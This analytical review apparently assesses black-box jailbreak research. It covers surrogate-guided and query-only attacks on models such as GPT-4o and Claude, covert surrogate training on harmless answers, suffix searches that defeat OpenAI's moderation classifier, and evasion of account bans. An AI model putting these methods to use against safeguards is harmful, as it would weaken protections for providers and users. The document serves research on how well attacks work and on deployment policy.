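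The small lead on Claude Haiku 5.5 may reflect a limit of this approach. A finer judge helps when a reply is evasive or half-complete, because the attacker learns what is missing. It helps little when comparing two flat refusals. A surrogate's estimate should be most valuable in that case, and TriageFuzz did have its largest lead on the target that refused most. But Chen and colleagues did not test Claude Haiku 5.5, and Tan and colleagues did not test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so neither experiment shows whether a surrogate would help where JSB has only a small lead.

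### Learning from other goals

A single refusal shows almost nothing about how close a prompt came to working, but the prompt's success rate over many goals shows how effective it is. If one prompt has worked for 6 goals out of 20 and another for only 1, the attacker has reason to try the first on the next goal. Gohil's attack, JCB, therefore starts with 20 general prompts, sends slightly altered versions of them with different harmful requests, and uses each prompt more often as its successes increase. Self-transfer, which Andriushchenko and colleagues used on targets that return probabilities, also relies on the tendency of prompts that worked for earlier goals to work for later ones.

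Gohil allowed JCB up to 4,000 queries in total for the 400 HarmBench requests, or 10 per request. JCB succeeded on an average of 61% of requests across 21 models, most of them open and from 2023. The next best attack that didn't use the target's weights averaged 54%. On Llama-2-7B, JCB reached 37%, compared with 9.3% for both PAIR and TAP. GCG reached only 32.5%, even though it used the target's gradients.

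JCB did much worse on some newer models. It succeeded on 86% of requests to DeepSeek-V3.1, but on 42% of those to GPT-4o, 25% to GPT-4.1 and 9% to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Gohil also reports that JCB averaged 4.7 queries per successful jailbreak on Llama-2-7B, but this figure excludes the requests on which the attack failed. JCB succeeded on 148 of the 400 requests. If it used its full allowance of 4,000 queries, it made about 27 queries per success.

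JCB uses no open-weight models. A version of GPT-4o wrote the 20 starting prompts, GPT-4.1 judged the replies, and a simple program altered the prompts. The attack's success rates therefore roughly indicate what an attacker could do with this method if no open models existed. JCB needs many goals to learn from, so it is better suited to an attacker with a long list of requests than to one with a single request.

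### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

TriageFuzz's 84% on GPT-4o, JSB's 89.8% and JCB's 61% are not directly comparable, because the studies used different requests, judges, attacker models and targets. Each of these can change a success rate by more than the differences between the attacks. Qwen2.5-7B is one of the few targets that appear in two of the studies, and the table gives success rates on it after 10 queries.

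| Study | Requests | Judge | Attacker model | PAIR | TAP | The study's own attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | HarmBench | MD-Judge | Vicuna-13B (for TriageFuzz) | 41.5% | 53% | 79% (TriageFuzz) |
| Tan and colleagues | AdvBench | HarmBench classifier | Vicuna-13B | 37% | 32% | 78% (JSB) |
| Tan and colleagues | AdvBench | HarmBench classifier | Mixtral-8x7B | 57% | 76% | 86% (JSB) |
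| Tan and colleagues | MaliciousInstruct | HarmBench classifier | Mixtral-8x7B | 77% | 91% | 95% (JSB) |

TAP's success rate ranges from 32% to 91% with the same target and budget. With Vicuna-13B as the attacker model, TriageFuzz and JSB reach 79% and 78%. A query-only attack can therefore have nearly the same reported success rate as the hybrid on the same target and budget, but TAP's results vary too much for this to show that the two attacks are equally strong.

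The ranking of attacks also depends on how many calls to the target are allowed. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 existing attacks, none of which uses a surrogate, on the same 200 HarmBench requests with the same call limits. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests within 5 calls, while Best-of-N, which repeatedly sends randomly altered copies of the request, succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N succeeded on 96% and TAP on 91.5%.

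The same experiment suggests that TriageFuzz has not yet been compared with the strongest attacks. Over five targets and up to 100 calls, the three attacks it was compared with averaged 44% (GPTFuzz), 61% (PAIR) and 70% (TAP). ReNeLLM, a query-only attack in which an attacker model rewrites the request, averaged 99%. On GPT-4o it reached 98.5% with an average of fewer than four calls per request. CipherChat, a set of five fixed prompts published in 2023, reached 96% on GPT-4o.

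The tests by He and colleagues used a different judge, LlamaGuard4, which may accept replies that MD-Judge would reject, so these figures don't prove that ReNeLLM or CipherChat would beat TriageFuzz. But Chen and colleagues included neither attack, so their comparison doesn't show that TriageFuzz beats the best query-only attack available.

ReNeLLM also shows that a local model can save queries without imitating the target. Before sending a rewritten prompt, it has the attacker model check that the prompt is still a harmful request, and it rewrites the prompt again if not. This takes many calls to the attacker model but keeps useless prompts from reaching the target. Proxy filtering saves queries in a similar way, but ReNeLLM doesn't try to predict the target's response.

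### The choice of attacker model

Apart from JCB, most attacks in these studies that use an attacker model use an open one. He et al. used Qwen2.5-7B for every attack that needed an attacker model, partly because open weights avoid dependence on a provider's safety filters. So when a hybrid attack beats PAIR or TAP, both attackers usually have access to open weights, and even a perfectly controlled comparison would measure only the benefit of the surrogate.

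The choice of attacker model can matter more than the choice of surrogate. Chen and colleagues tested TriageFuzz with different models in both roles. After 10 queries, the choice of surrogate changed the average success rate over six targets by half a percentage point, while replacing Vicuna-13B with Gemma-3-12B as the attacker model raised it from 64% to 82.5%. After 25 queries, the gain was less than 2 points because the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with either attacker model.

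Other attacks are even more sensitive to the choice of attacker model. When Tan and colleagues replaced Mixtral-8x7B with Vicuna-13B as the attacker, TAP's success rate on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 76% to 32%, and PAIR's fell from 57% to 37%. JSB's fell by only 8 points. A researcher who used the stronger attacker model for a new hybrid attack and the weaker one for TAP could therefore report a lead of over 40 points even if the surrogate contributed nothing.

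These experiments exchange one open attacker model for another, and the results suggest that newer models make better attackers. Vicuna-13B and Gemma-3-12B are about the same size, but Vicuna dates from 2023 and Gemma from 2025. For someone deciding whether to release the next open model, its skill at writing prompts may therefore matter more than its value as a surrogate. The experiments don't show that open attacker models are better than closed ones. A closed model may refuse to help, but GPT-4o wrote the starting prompts for JCB, which suggests that refusals are not always an obstacle.

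## Surrogates trained on the target's own answers

An attacker who has sent 5,000 altered cat photographs to a closed classifier has 5,000 labelled examples from near the classifier's boundary between cats and foxes. Agreement between the surrogate and the target matters most in that region, so training the surrogate on these examples could make it a better guide for the next attack.

The attacker can fine-tune an open model, training it further from its published weights, or train a small predictor from scratch. Training from scratch doesn't require a capable open model, but the predictor has to learn everything from the target's answers. Suya and colleagues note that earlier attempts to copy an image classifier this way had worked only on very small datasets. A predictor with a narrower task, such as guessing whether the target will refuse a prompt, has much less to learn.

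### Labels left over from an attack

Suya and colleagues retrained their surrogates on images that the query search had already sent to the target, so retraining needed no extra queries. They left out the random probes and kept the images that the search had moved along its estimated gradient, because these are more informative about where the target's boundary lies. The table shows the effect of retraining on attacks against ordinary targets.

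| Images | Search | Direct transfers | Queries per success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | AutoZOOM | 60.6% → 74.7% | 282 → 194 | 98.9% → 99.5% |
| MNIST | NES | 60.6% → 76.9% | 1,000 → 671 | 89.2% → 92.2% |
| CIFAR10 | AutoZOOM | 65.6% → 19.7% | 276 → 459 | 98.2% → 96.3% |
| CIFAR10 | NES | 65.6% → 40.7% | 340 → 427 | 99.8% → 99.6% |

Retraining saved about a third of the queries on MNIST and made the attack worse on CIFAR10. Against adversarially trained targets, it saved 14% and 26% of the queries on MNIST and made almost no difference on CIFAR10. The experiment did not cover ImageNet because attacks and retraining would have taken too much computing time.

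Suya and colleagues aren't sure what caused the failure on CIFAR10, but they suspect that the images from one search are too alike to teach the surrogate much. They cite evidence that MNIST models learn well from odd examples, while CIFAR10 models learn better from typical ones. The surrogates may also have forgotten some of their original training, since the retraining set began with only 1,000 ordinary images and the standard CIFAR10 training set has 50,000. Mixing in more ordinary images, or leaving some of the surrogates unchanged, might prevent this.

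### Retraining PAL's proxy

PAL can fine-tune its proxy, Vicuna-7B, on the target's replies after every round. Sitawarin and colleagues ran the attack with and without this step. The last column of the table is an estimate that assumes every failed run used its full 25,000 queries.

| Target | Success rate | Queries in a successful run | Queries per success, including failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
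| Llama-2-7B | 48% → 42% | 10,700 → 13,400 | 38,000 → 48,000 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 78% → 84% | 1,700 → 2,800 | 8,800 → 7,600 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 70% → 74% | 3,700 → 6,100 | 14,400 → 14,900 |

With 50 requests per target, these differences in success rate amount to three, three and two requests, so they could easily be due to chance. Fine-tuning lowered the success rate on all three targets under the stricter measure, which counts a success only if the target produced the intended opening word for word. It also raised the average cost of a successful run from $1.54 to $1.93 on Llama-2-7B, from $0.24 to $0.40 on the June version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from $0.53 to $0.88 on the November version.

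This is surprising because fine-tuning did make the proxy's and target's losses fall together. Sitawarin and colleagues think this explains why fine-tuning generally helps, but their own results provide little evidence that fine-tuning does generally help.

Several factors probably explain why better agreement helped so little. PAL's filter has to rank candidates within a single round, and the proxy's and target's losses can fall together from one round to the next without the proxy ranking any better. Fine-tuning also comes too late to improve the warm start, and the warm start may account for much of PAL's lead over RAL. Many training examples contain only a token or two of the target's reply, because PAL drops many candidates that early. Even a perfect copy of the target would have had limited value, since the target's own gradients help this kind of search only moderately.

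The downloaded proxy may already have been trained on outputs from the target developer's models. Sitawarin and colleagues point out that many open models are trained on published conversations with proprietary ones. An attacker who downloads such a model gets some of the benefit of retraining without sending any queries.

### Copying harmless answers

PAL's training data come from harmful requests, which a provider may notice. In *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Benign Data Mirroring*, Mu, He and colleagues (2024) instead collected the target's answers to harmless instructions, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on them, and searched for jailbreaks on this local copy. They then sent the target three prompts for each harmful request and counted a success if any of them worked. The target's replies to harmful prompts never guide the search, so this is a transfer attack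 with a specially trained surrogate.

The table shows success rates for two search methods, GCG and AutoDAN, by the number of harmless exchanges used for training. StrongReject is a collection of harmful requests that are more specific than those in AdvBench.

| Target | Requests | Search | No training | 1,000 exchanges | 20,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | AdvBench | GCG | 0% | 46% | 92% |
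| GPT-3.5 Turbo | AdvBench | AutoDAN | 32% | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | StrongReject | GCG | 0% | 22% | 52% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | StrongReject | AutoDAN | 17% | 67% | 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | AdvBench | GCG | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini | AdvBench | AutoDAN | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-4o mini | StrongReject | GCG | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | StrongReject | AutoDAN | 3% | 5% | 5% |

The gains on GPT-3.5 Turbo are very large, but most of them disappear on the newer GPT-4o mini. The GCG figures are also fragile. Each GCG run produced one suffix for all the requests, so a figure such as 92% depends more on how well three suffixes happened to work than on 50 separate tests. When Mu and colleagues trained on the same 20,000 exchanges with direct preference optimisation instead, GCG's success on AdvBench fell from 92% to 0%, while AutoDAN's stayed at 80%.

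The copy's resemblance to the target may not be why it worked. Before fine-tuning, GCG found no working jailbreaks on Llama 3 8B Instruct, so it had none to transfer. After fine-tuning, it succeeded on that local model for every request. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so part of the gain may come from having a local model that GCG can break.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, guarded against this problem. They also fine-tuned a surrogate on the target's harmless answers, but mixed in the surrogate's own refusals of harmful requests so that it would keep refusing. They tested three pairs of open models from different developers, using 52,000 harmless instructions. Training made the two models in each pair represent prompts more similarly, and jailbreaks developed on the trained surrogate transferred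 better than those developed on the original. This supports the idea that similarity between models helps jailbreaks transfer, although none of the targets was a closed commercial model.

Mu and colleagues report the training queries separately from the attack queries. Divided among the 50 AdvBench requests, the training queries come to 20 per request for the smaller training set and 400 for the larger. In the same experiment, PAIR, which needs no surrogate, succeeded on 84% of requests with about 140 queries each. AutoDAN with the smaller training set succeeded on 80% with far fewer queries, 23 per request including training. GCG with the larger set used 403 per request, also including training.

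Whether training a surrogate takes fewer queries than PAIR depends on the number of goals. For a single goal, training on 1,000 exchanges brings the total to 1,003 queries, seven times as many as PAIR. This version uses fewer queries than PAIR from the eighth goal onwards, and the version trained on 20,000 exchanges does so only from the 146th.

Mu and colleagues cared more about how many queries looked suspicious. A small open classifier from Meta flagged about 27 of PAIR's queries per request as jailbreak attempts, compared with 1.5 for AutoDAN with the smaller training set. It flagged almost none of the harmless training queries, but the final prompts still have to get past the provider's filters, and the method doesn't help with that.

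### Predicting which prompts will work

A surrogate can be useful if it predicts which prompts will succeed, even if it doesn't reproduce the target's answers. Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2025) trained such a predictor in *Distillability of LLM Security Logic*. They worded each of 80 harmful requests in 75 ways, sent every version to the target 20 times and recorded how often each one succeeded. Then they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 60 of the requests to predict which of two wordings of the same request would succeed more often.

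On the other 20 requests, the predictor was right 69% of the time for GPT-4o mini, 73% for a Qwen model and 79% for Llama-3-8B, compared with 50% for guessing. The test was easier because it left out pairs whose success rates differed by less than 20 percentage points. The predictor did better at judging which wording would more often get a long reply instead of a short refusal, reaching 91% accuracy for GPT-4o mini. All the prompts belonged to one family of attacks, and Zhang and colleagues don't know whether the method works for others.

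They then used the predictor to decide which wordings to try first. On HarmBench requests to GPT-4o mini, this cut the expected number of queries before the first success from 65.5 to 14.7. Across three targets and two sets of requests, the reduction ranged from 62% to 88%.

These savings are overstated because the control is inefficient. In both versions, the attacker tries a failing wording 20 times before moving on. Suppose half the wordings of a request always work and half never do. If the attacker tries them in random order, finding one that works takes an average of 21 queries under this rule, but two if the attacker tries each wording only once. A perfect predictor needs one query, so it saves 95% of the queries compared with the 20-try rule and 50% compared with trying each wording once.

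The reported savings also don't count the queries used to collect training data. Zhang and colleagues made 120,000 calls to each target, 90,000 of them for the requests used in training. Even if the reported savings are accurate, the attacker would need about 800 further requests to make up for those 90,000 queries in the best of the six cases, and nearly 10,000 in the worst. A smaller training set might have been enough, but they didn't report how accuracy depends on its size.

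### The starting model and the queries

Two studies compare the retrained surrogate with the original one and with no surrogate. When Suya and colleagues attacked MNIST with AutoZOOM, a successful attack took 1,610 queries without surrogates, 282 with the original ones and 194 after retraining. The original surrogates account for 94% of the total saving. With NES they account for 87%. On CIFAR10 they account for all of it, because retraining increased the number of queries, undoing part of their saving.

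Sitawarin and colleagues make the same comparison for Llama-2-7B. The success rate was 26% without a proxy, 48% with Vicuna as downloaded and 42% with Vicuna after fine-tuning. So in both comparisons that include all three versions, most or all of the benefit came from the proxy model as it was before fine-tuning.

The results were very different in the harmless-answer experiments, where fine-tuning raised success on GPT-3.5 Turbo by 48 points with AutoDAN and 92 with GCG. But not all of that gain came from the target's answers. Mu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on a public dataset, apparently the same instructions with their original answers instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo's, and GCG then succeeded on 50% of requests. If the instructions were the same, more than half of the 92% required no training queries. However, an older OpenAI model wrote the original answers, so they may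 have resembled the target's.

The choice of starting model mattered even more. Mu and colleagues trained four other open models on the same 20,000 exchanges: GPT2-XL, Llama 2 7B Chat, Vicuna 7B and the base version of Llama 3 8B. GCG succeeded on at least 96% of requests against each copy, but none of the resulting prompts worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo. This suggests that 20,000 answers are no use without the right open model to train, though each zero again rests on a few suffixes. It is also odd that the base version of Llama 3 8B failed completely when the instruction-trained version did so well. A repeat with AutoDAN, whose results were steadier, would be more convincing.

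At the other extreme, an attacker can do without a capable starting model. *Towards Universal and Black-Box Query-Response Only Attack on LLMs with QROA* (Jawad, Chenik and Brunel, 2024) uses a tiny network with about 70,000 trainable parameters. The network learns from graded text replies which suffixes are likely to work, and chooses the next ones to send. Its only pretrained part is a set of word vectors from GPT-2, an open model from 2019, so withholding new models would not affect it. It trains on the attack's own queries, which count towards the query budget.

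With 25,000 queries per request, QROA succeeded on 90% of AdvBench requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 42% to GPT-4o mini and 24% to Llama-2-7B. An attack counted as successful if its best suffix worked in at least a fifth of repeated trials. The figure for Llama-2-7B is close to RAL's 26%, even though RAL had access to token probabilities. But Jawad and colleagues didn't run the search without the predictor, so the predictor's contribution is unknown.

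A modified version reached 82% on Llama-2-7B, but it relied much more on open weights. Jawad and colleagues replaced GPT-2's word vectors with Vicuna's and started the search from ten suffixes that GCG had found for other requests. GCG needs a model's weights, so the result doesn't show what an attacker could learn from the target's replies alone.

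## Evidence from deployed systems

Commercial services differ from laboratory targets because the provider can hide scores, replace the model, put filters in front of it or close an attacker's account. Some of these measures hinder every attack, while others change how much a surrogate helps.

### Which services return scores

PAL and GCQ need token probabilities from the target. In early 2024, Sitawarin and colleagues surveyed nine language model APIs from six companies and found that five returned these probabilities.

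| Token probabilities returned | APIs |
|---|---|
| All tokens | Cohere Generate, GooseAI |
| Five most likely tokens | OpenAI, Google PaLM 2 Chat, Google PaLM 2 Text |
| None | Anthropic, Cohere Chat, Google Gemini, TogetherAI |

So even when these attacks were new, they could not have worked on Claude or Gemini through those APIs. Google's older PaLM 2 models returned probabilities, but their replacement, Gemini, did not.

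Around September 2023, OpenAI stopped returning probabilities for text that the user supplies, which had been the direct way to measure how likely the model was to give the reply an attacker wanted. Hayase and colleagues used a more expensive method in their attack on GPT-3.5, but an API change in March 2024 blocked that method too. In May 2024, attackers could still infer the hidden probabilities, but at a much higher cost.

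The restrictions now depend on the model. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the official reference for one of its main APIs, says that newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply, may not support every setting. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the API error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Logprobs are the logarithms of token probabilities. A post in another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, says this restriction began with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

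OpenAI's *Model guidance* states that users can't switch off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so these models probably return no probabilities. Users can switch it off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so those models might still return them. Some older models without reasoning did return them. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user confirms that a request for the 20 most likely tokens worked on GPT-4.1 nano. OpenAI has since announced that it will shut down that model on 23 October 2026.

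Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that PAL can't attack an API that offers neither token probabilities nor a way to adjust them. Hiding scores also blocks attacks that use no surrogate, including the random search by Andriushchenko and colleagues, the proxy-free version of GCQ, and RAL, so it doesn't favour attackers who have surrogates. But PAL's lead over RAL depends on a kind of access that many of OpenAI's newer models don't offer.

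Hiding probability scores deprives some ordinary customers of a way to judge how confident a model is in its answer. It also does nothing against attacks that need only text responses, such as PAIR, TAP and the hybrid TriageFuzz.

### Queries alone against a moderation classifier

Many providers run a moderation classifier, a separate model that flags harmful text. In early 2024, Hayase and colleagues attacked the OpenAI classifier that the company then described as its most robust. They had no similar model to run locally and used no surrogate. Guided by 20 harmful strings, their attack searched for a single suffix that would stop the classifier from flagging any text it was added to. After 2,000 requests of 32 queries each, or 64,000 queries in all, the suffix worked on 99.2% of 554 other strings.

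Even without a suffix, the classifier failed to flag 197 of the full set of 574 strings, or 34%. If the same share applies to the 554 test strings, the classifier would have flagged about 364 of them without the attack. The attack failed on only four or five, so its success rate on those 364 would still be about 99%.

When Hayase and colleagues searched for a separate suffix for each string, they reached a 91% success rate on OpenAI's classifier and 87% on Llama Guard with 320 queries per string.

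The conditions suited a query-only attack very well. The classifier was free to use and returned a score for each category of harm, so the attacker could measure small improvements. The experiment did not test a hybrid attack, which might have needed far fewer than the 64,000 queries used. But it shows that an attacker can defeat a deployed safety system without an open model that resembles it. Hayase and colleagues conclude that a defence will not be effective if it only stops attacks from transferring between models.

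*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports an automated attack that defeated strong classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI without using gradients or classifier scores.

### Images sent to vision-language models

The case for using surrogates is stronger when attacking vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and reply in text. A surrogate's gradients are more useful for altering pixels than for altering words, and the target's replies include no score to guide a query-based search.

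*Mosaic* (Lan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested a hybrid attack on three closed models: GPT-4o (the May 2024 version), Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The attack alters an image using the combined gradients of three open surrogates, varies the wording of the request and sends both to the target. GPT-4o then grades the reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or more counts as success, and otherwise the attack continues for up to ten rounds.

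Mosaic uses the target's replies to decide when to stop and which attempt to keep, but not to choose how to change the image. It is therefore closer to a series of transfer attempts than to a warm start followed by a query search.

Lan and colleagues tested the attack on 1,680 harmful requests, removing parts of it one at a time. They also ran two earlier attacks: QR, which rewords the request in a fixed way and uses no surrogate, and JPS, which alters the image using one surrogate. The table shows the success rates.

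| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic, three surrogates | 69.7% | 70.7% | 67.0% |
| Mosaic, best single surrogate | 61.5% | 62.0% | 58.9% |
| Mosaic without the changes to the text | 54.9% | 55.3% | 51.9% |
| Mosaic without the surrogate-made image | 44.8% | 42.9% | 40.4% |
| JPS, one surrogate | 50.8% | 46.5% | 45.6% |
| QR, no surrogate | 34.0% | 26.5% | 30.1% |

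Removing the surrogate-made image lowered the success rate by 25 to 28 percentage points, slightly more than PAL's 22-point lead over RAL. With so many requests, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. It was also measured on commercial models, unlike the PAL comparison.

The comparison may still overstate the surrogates' contribution. The full attack checks the target's reply every 20 steps while it alters the image, so it can test several different images per round. The reduced version has less to vary without those alterations, so it may have made fewer distinct attempts. GPT-4o decides both when to stop and whether the attack succeeded, so more attempts also mean more chances for it to grade a harmless reply as harmful. A fairer control would alter the pixels at random, by the same amount and with the same number of queries.

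The experiment also doesn't show that Mosaic beats the best query-only attack. QR is a weak baseline because it doesn't adapt to the target. The reduced version of Mosaic, which uses no surrogates, beat QR by 10 to 16 points and came within about 6 points of JPS on every target. A stronger search over wordings might close more of the gap. Lan and colleagues never removed the feedback from the target, so the results don't show how much of the success depends on repeated queries.

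Success rates varied widely by type of request. On Claude Haiku 4.5, QR succeeded on 68% of requests for health advice but only 8% of those about illegal activity. Mosaic succeeded on 95% and 56%, respectively. The tests with parts removed give only overall averages, so the benefit of the surrogate could be much larger or smaller for the most dangerous requests.

### Surrogate dependency

Before building the attack, Lan and colleagues measured how much the choice of surrogate matters. They made adversarial images on several open models and sent them to two open targets, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen-VL. Images made on a model from the target's family consistently worked better than images made on other models. Lan and colleagues call this surrogate dependency. It is a problem for attackers because the developer of a closed model has usually not published a closely related model.

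Using several surrogates partly makes up for this. Each of the three surrogates was useful alone, pairs did better on average, and all three together did best. Variety seemed to matter more than the strength of each surrogate. BLIP-2 was the weakest alone, yet adding it to the smaller LLaVA model helped more than adding the larger LLaVA model did. Results for image classifiers were similar, in that varied surrogates partly made up for the lack of one that closely matched the target.

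All three surrogates date from 2023, and the largest has only 13 billion parameters. Lan and colleagues compressed them to save memory. Two of the targets date from late 2025. If such old, small models are good enough, withholding the next open model would not prevent this attack, although a newer surrogate might make it stronger.

Providers can weaken the attack by altering images before the model receives them, which doesn't require controlling open weights. When Lan and colleagues applied JPEG compression or a slight blur to each image, success rates fell on all three target models. Blurring had the larger effect, but neither method stopped the attack.

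### Why field results are hard to interpret

Providers often replace their models before anyone can repeat an experiment. According to OpenAI, the two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that PAL attacked had shutdown dates of 13 September 2024 and 28 September 2026, so outside researchers can no longer run the missing RAL control on them. The GPT-4o version in the Mosaic experiment had a shutdown date of 23 October 2026.

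A model's answers can vary even when its version stays the same. Hayase and colleagues sent each successful GCQ prompt to GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct a second time, and about 90% produced the intended string again. If researchers run the hybrid attack one month and the control the next, a difference of a few percentage points may come from the service rather than the surrogate.

Account bans can affect surrogate benefit. A failed query in a laboratory costs a little money, but on a live service it may also raise a flag, and enough flags may end the attack. Suppose a provider closes an account after 50 flagged requests. A hybrid attack that needs 40 would succeed, but a query-only attack that needs 80 would not. In a laboratory test with a budget of 100 queries, both would succeed, and the test would show no surrogate benefit. Tests on live services can have the same flaw if the accounts are exempt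 from bans. Davies and colleagues used such accounts to attack OpenAI's classifier, and ordinary accounts would probably have lost access after repeated flags.

This suggests that laboratory results understate the value of saving queries. But a surrogate reduces the number of flags only if its candidates are less likely to raise them. GCQ, for example, produces strings of seemingly random tokens, and Hayase and colleagues expect that a filter for unnatural text would detect them. An attacker whose hybrid method sends fewer but more conspicuous prompts could lose their account sooner than one who uses a query-only method with ordinary sentences.

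Published results are also a selective sample. Researchers have little reason to write up failed attacks, and malicious attackers rarely publish anything. High success rates in papers therefore don't show how often attackers succeed in practice. This selection can also bias the evidence in favour of surrogates, because a new hybrid attack is more likely to be published if it beats the older attacks its designers chose for comparison.

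Few experiments on commercial models test an attack both with and without its surrogate. PAL, GCQ and TriageFuzz report no results on these models with the surrogate fully removed. Mosaic comes closest to this comparison, despite the doubts about its control.

None of these four attacks has results on a frontier model from late 2026. Their newest closed targets are Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were the smaller and cheaper models in their families. Newer models may be harder to attack, as Claude Haiku 5.5 was for the query-only JSB.

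### How far behind open models are

Open models have stayed fairly close to the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by how long ago a closed model first reached the open model's score on an index of general capability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

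The gap has not shrunk steadily. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release in November 2026. Raschka counts only publicly available models, so the gap to laboratories' private models may be larger.

A short gap between open and closed models reduces the reward for attacking a closed model, because an attacker who can wait three to six months may be able to use a modified open model instead. An index of general capability is only a rough guide to this wait, since open models may lag further behind in the skill the attacker needs. A more capable open model may still help an attacker who can't wait, if it also makes a better surrogate.

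Two models can be equally capable and still have different weaknesses, so a prompt developed on one need not work on the other. Hayase and colleagues cite results from Zou and colleagues, who developed prompts on the open Vicuna models and sent them to three much more capable closed models. The prompts worked 46% of the time on GPT-4 and 66% on Google's Bard, but only 2% on Claude. Vicuna's developers had trained it on published ChatGPT conversations, which may help explain the result for GPT-4 but not the higher one for Bard.

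A model can be a poor proxy even for another model in the same family. Hayase and colleagues tested Vicuna models as proxies for one another. The 13B model's gradients were almost as useful for attacking the 33B model as the 33B model's own. But the 13B model was a poor proxy for the 7B model, and the 7B model was a poor proxy for both larger ones.

Sitawarin and colleagues expect surrogates to remain useful because many models share an architecture, training data or a common ancestor. A capability index measures none of these. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months ahead of Amazon Ergo on Raschka's measure, but this lead doesn't show which would be the better surrogate for Claude.
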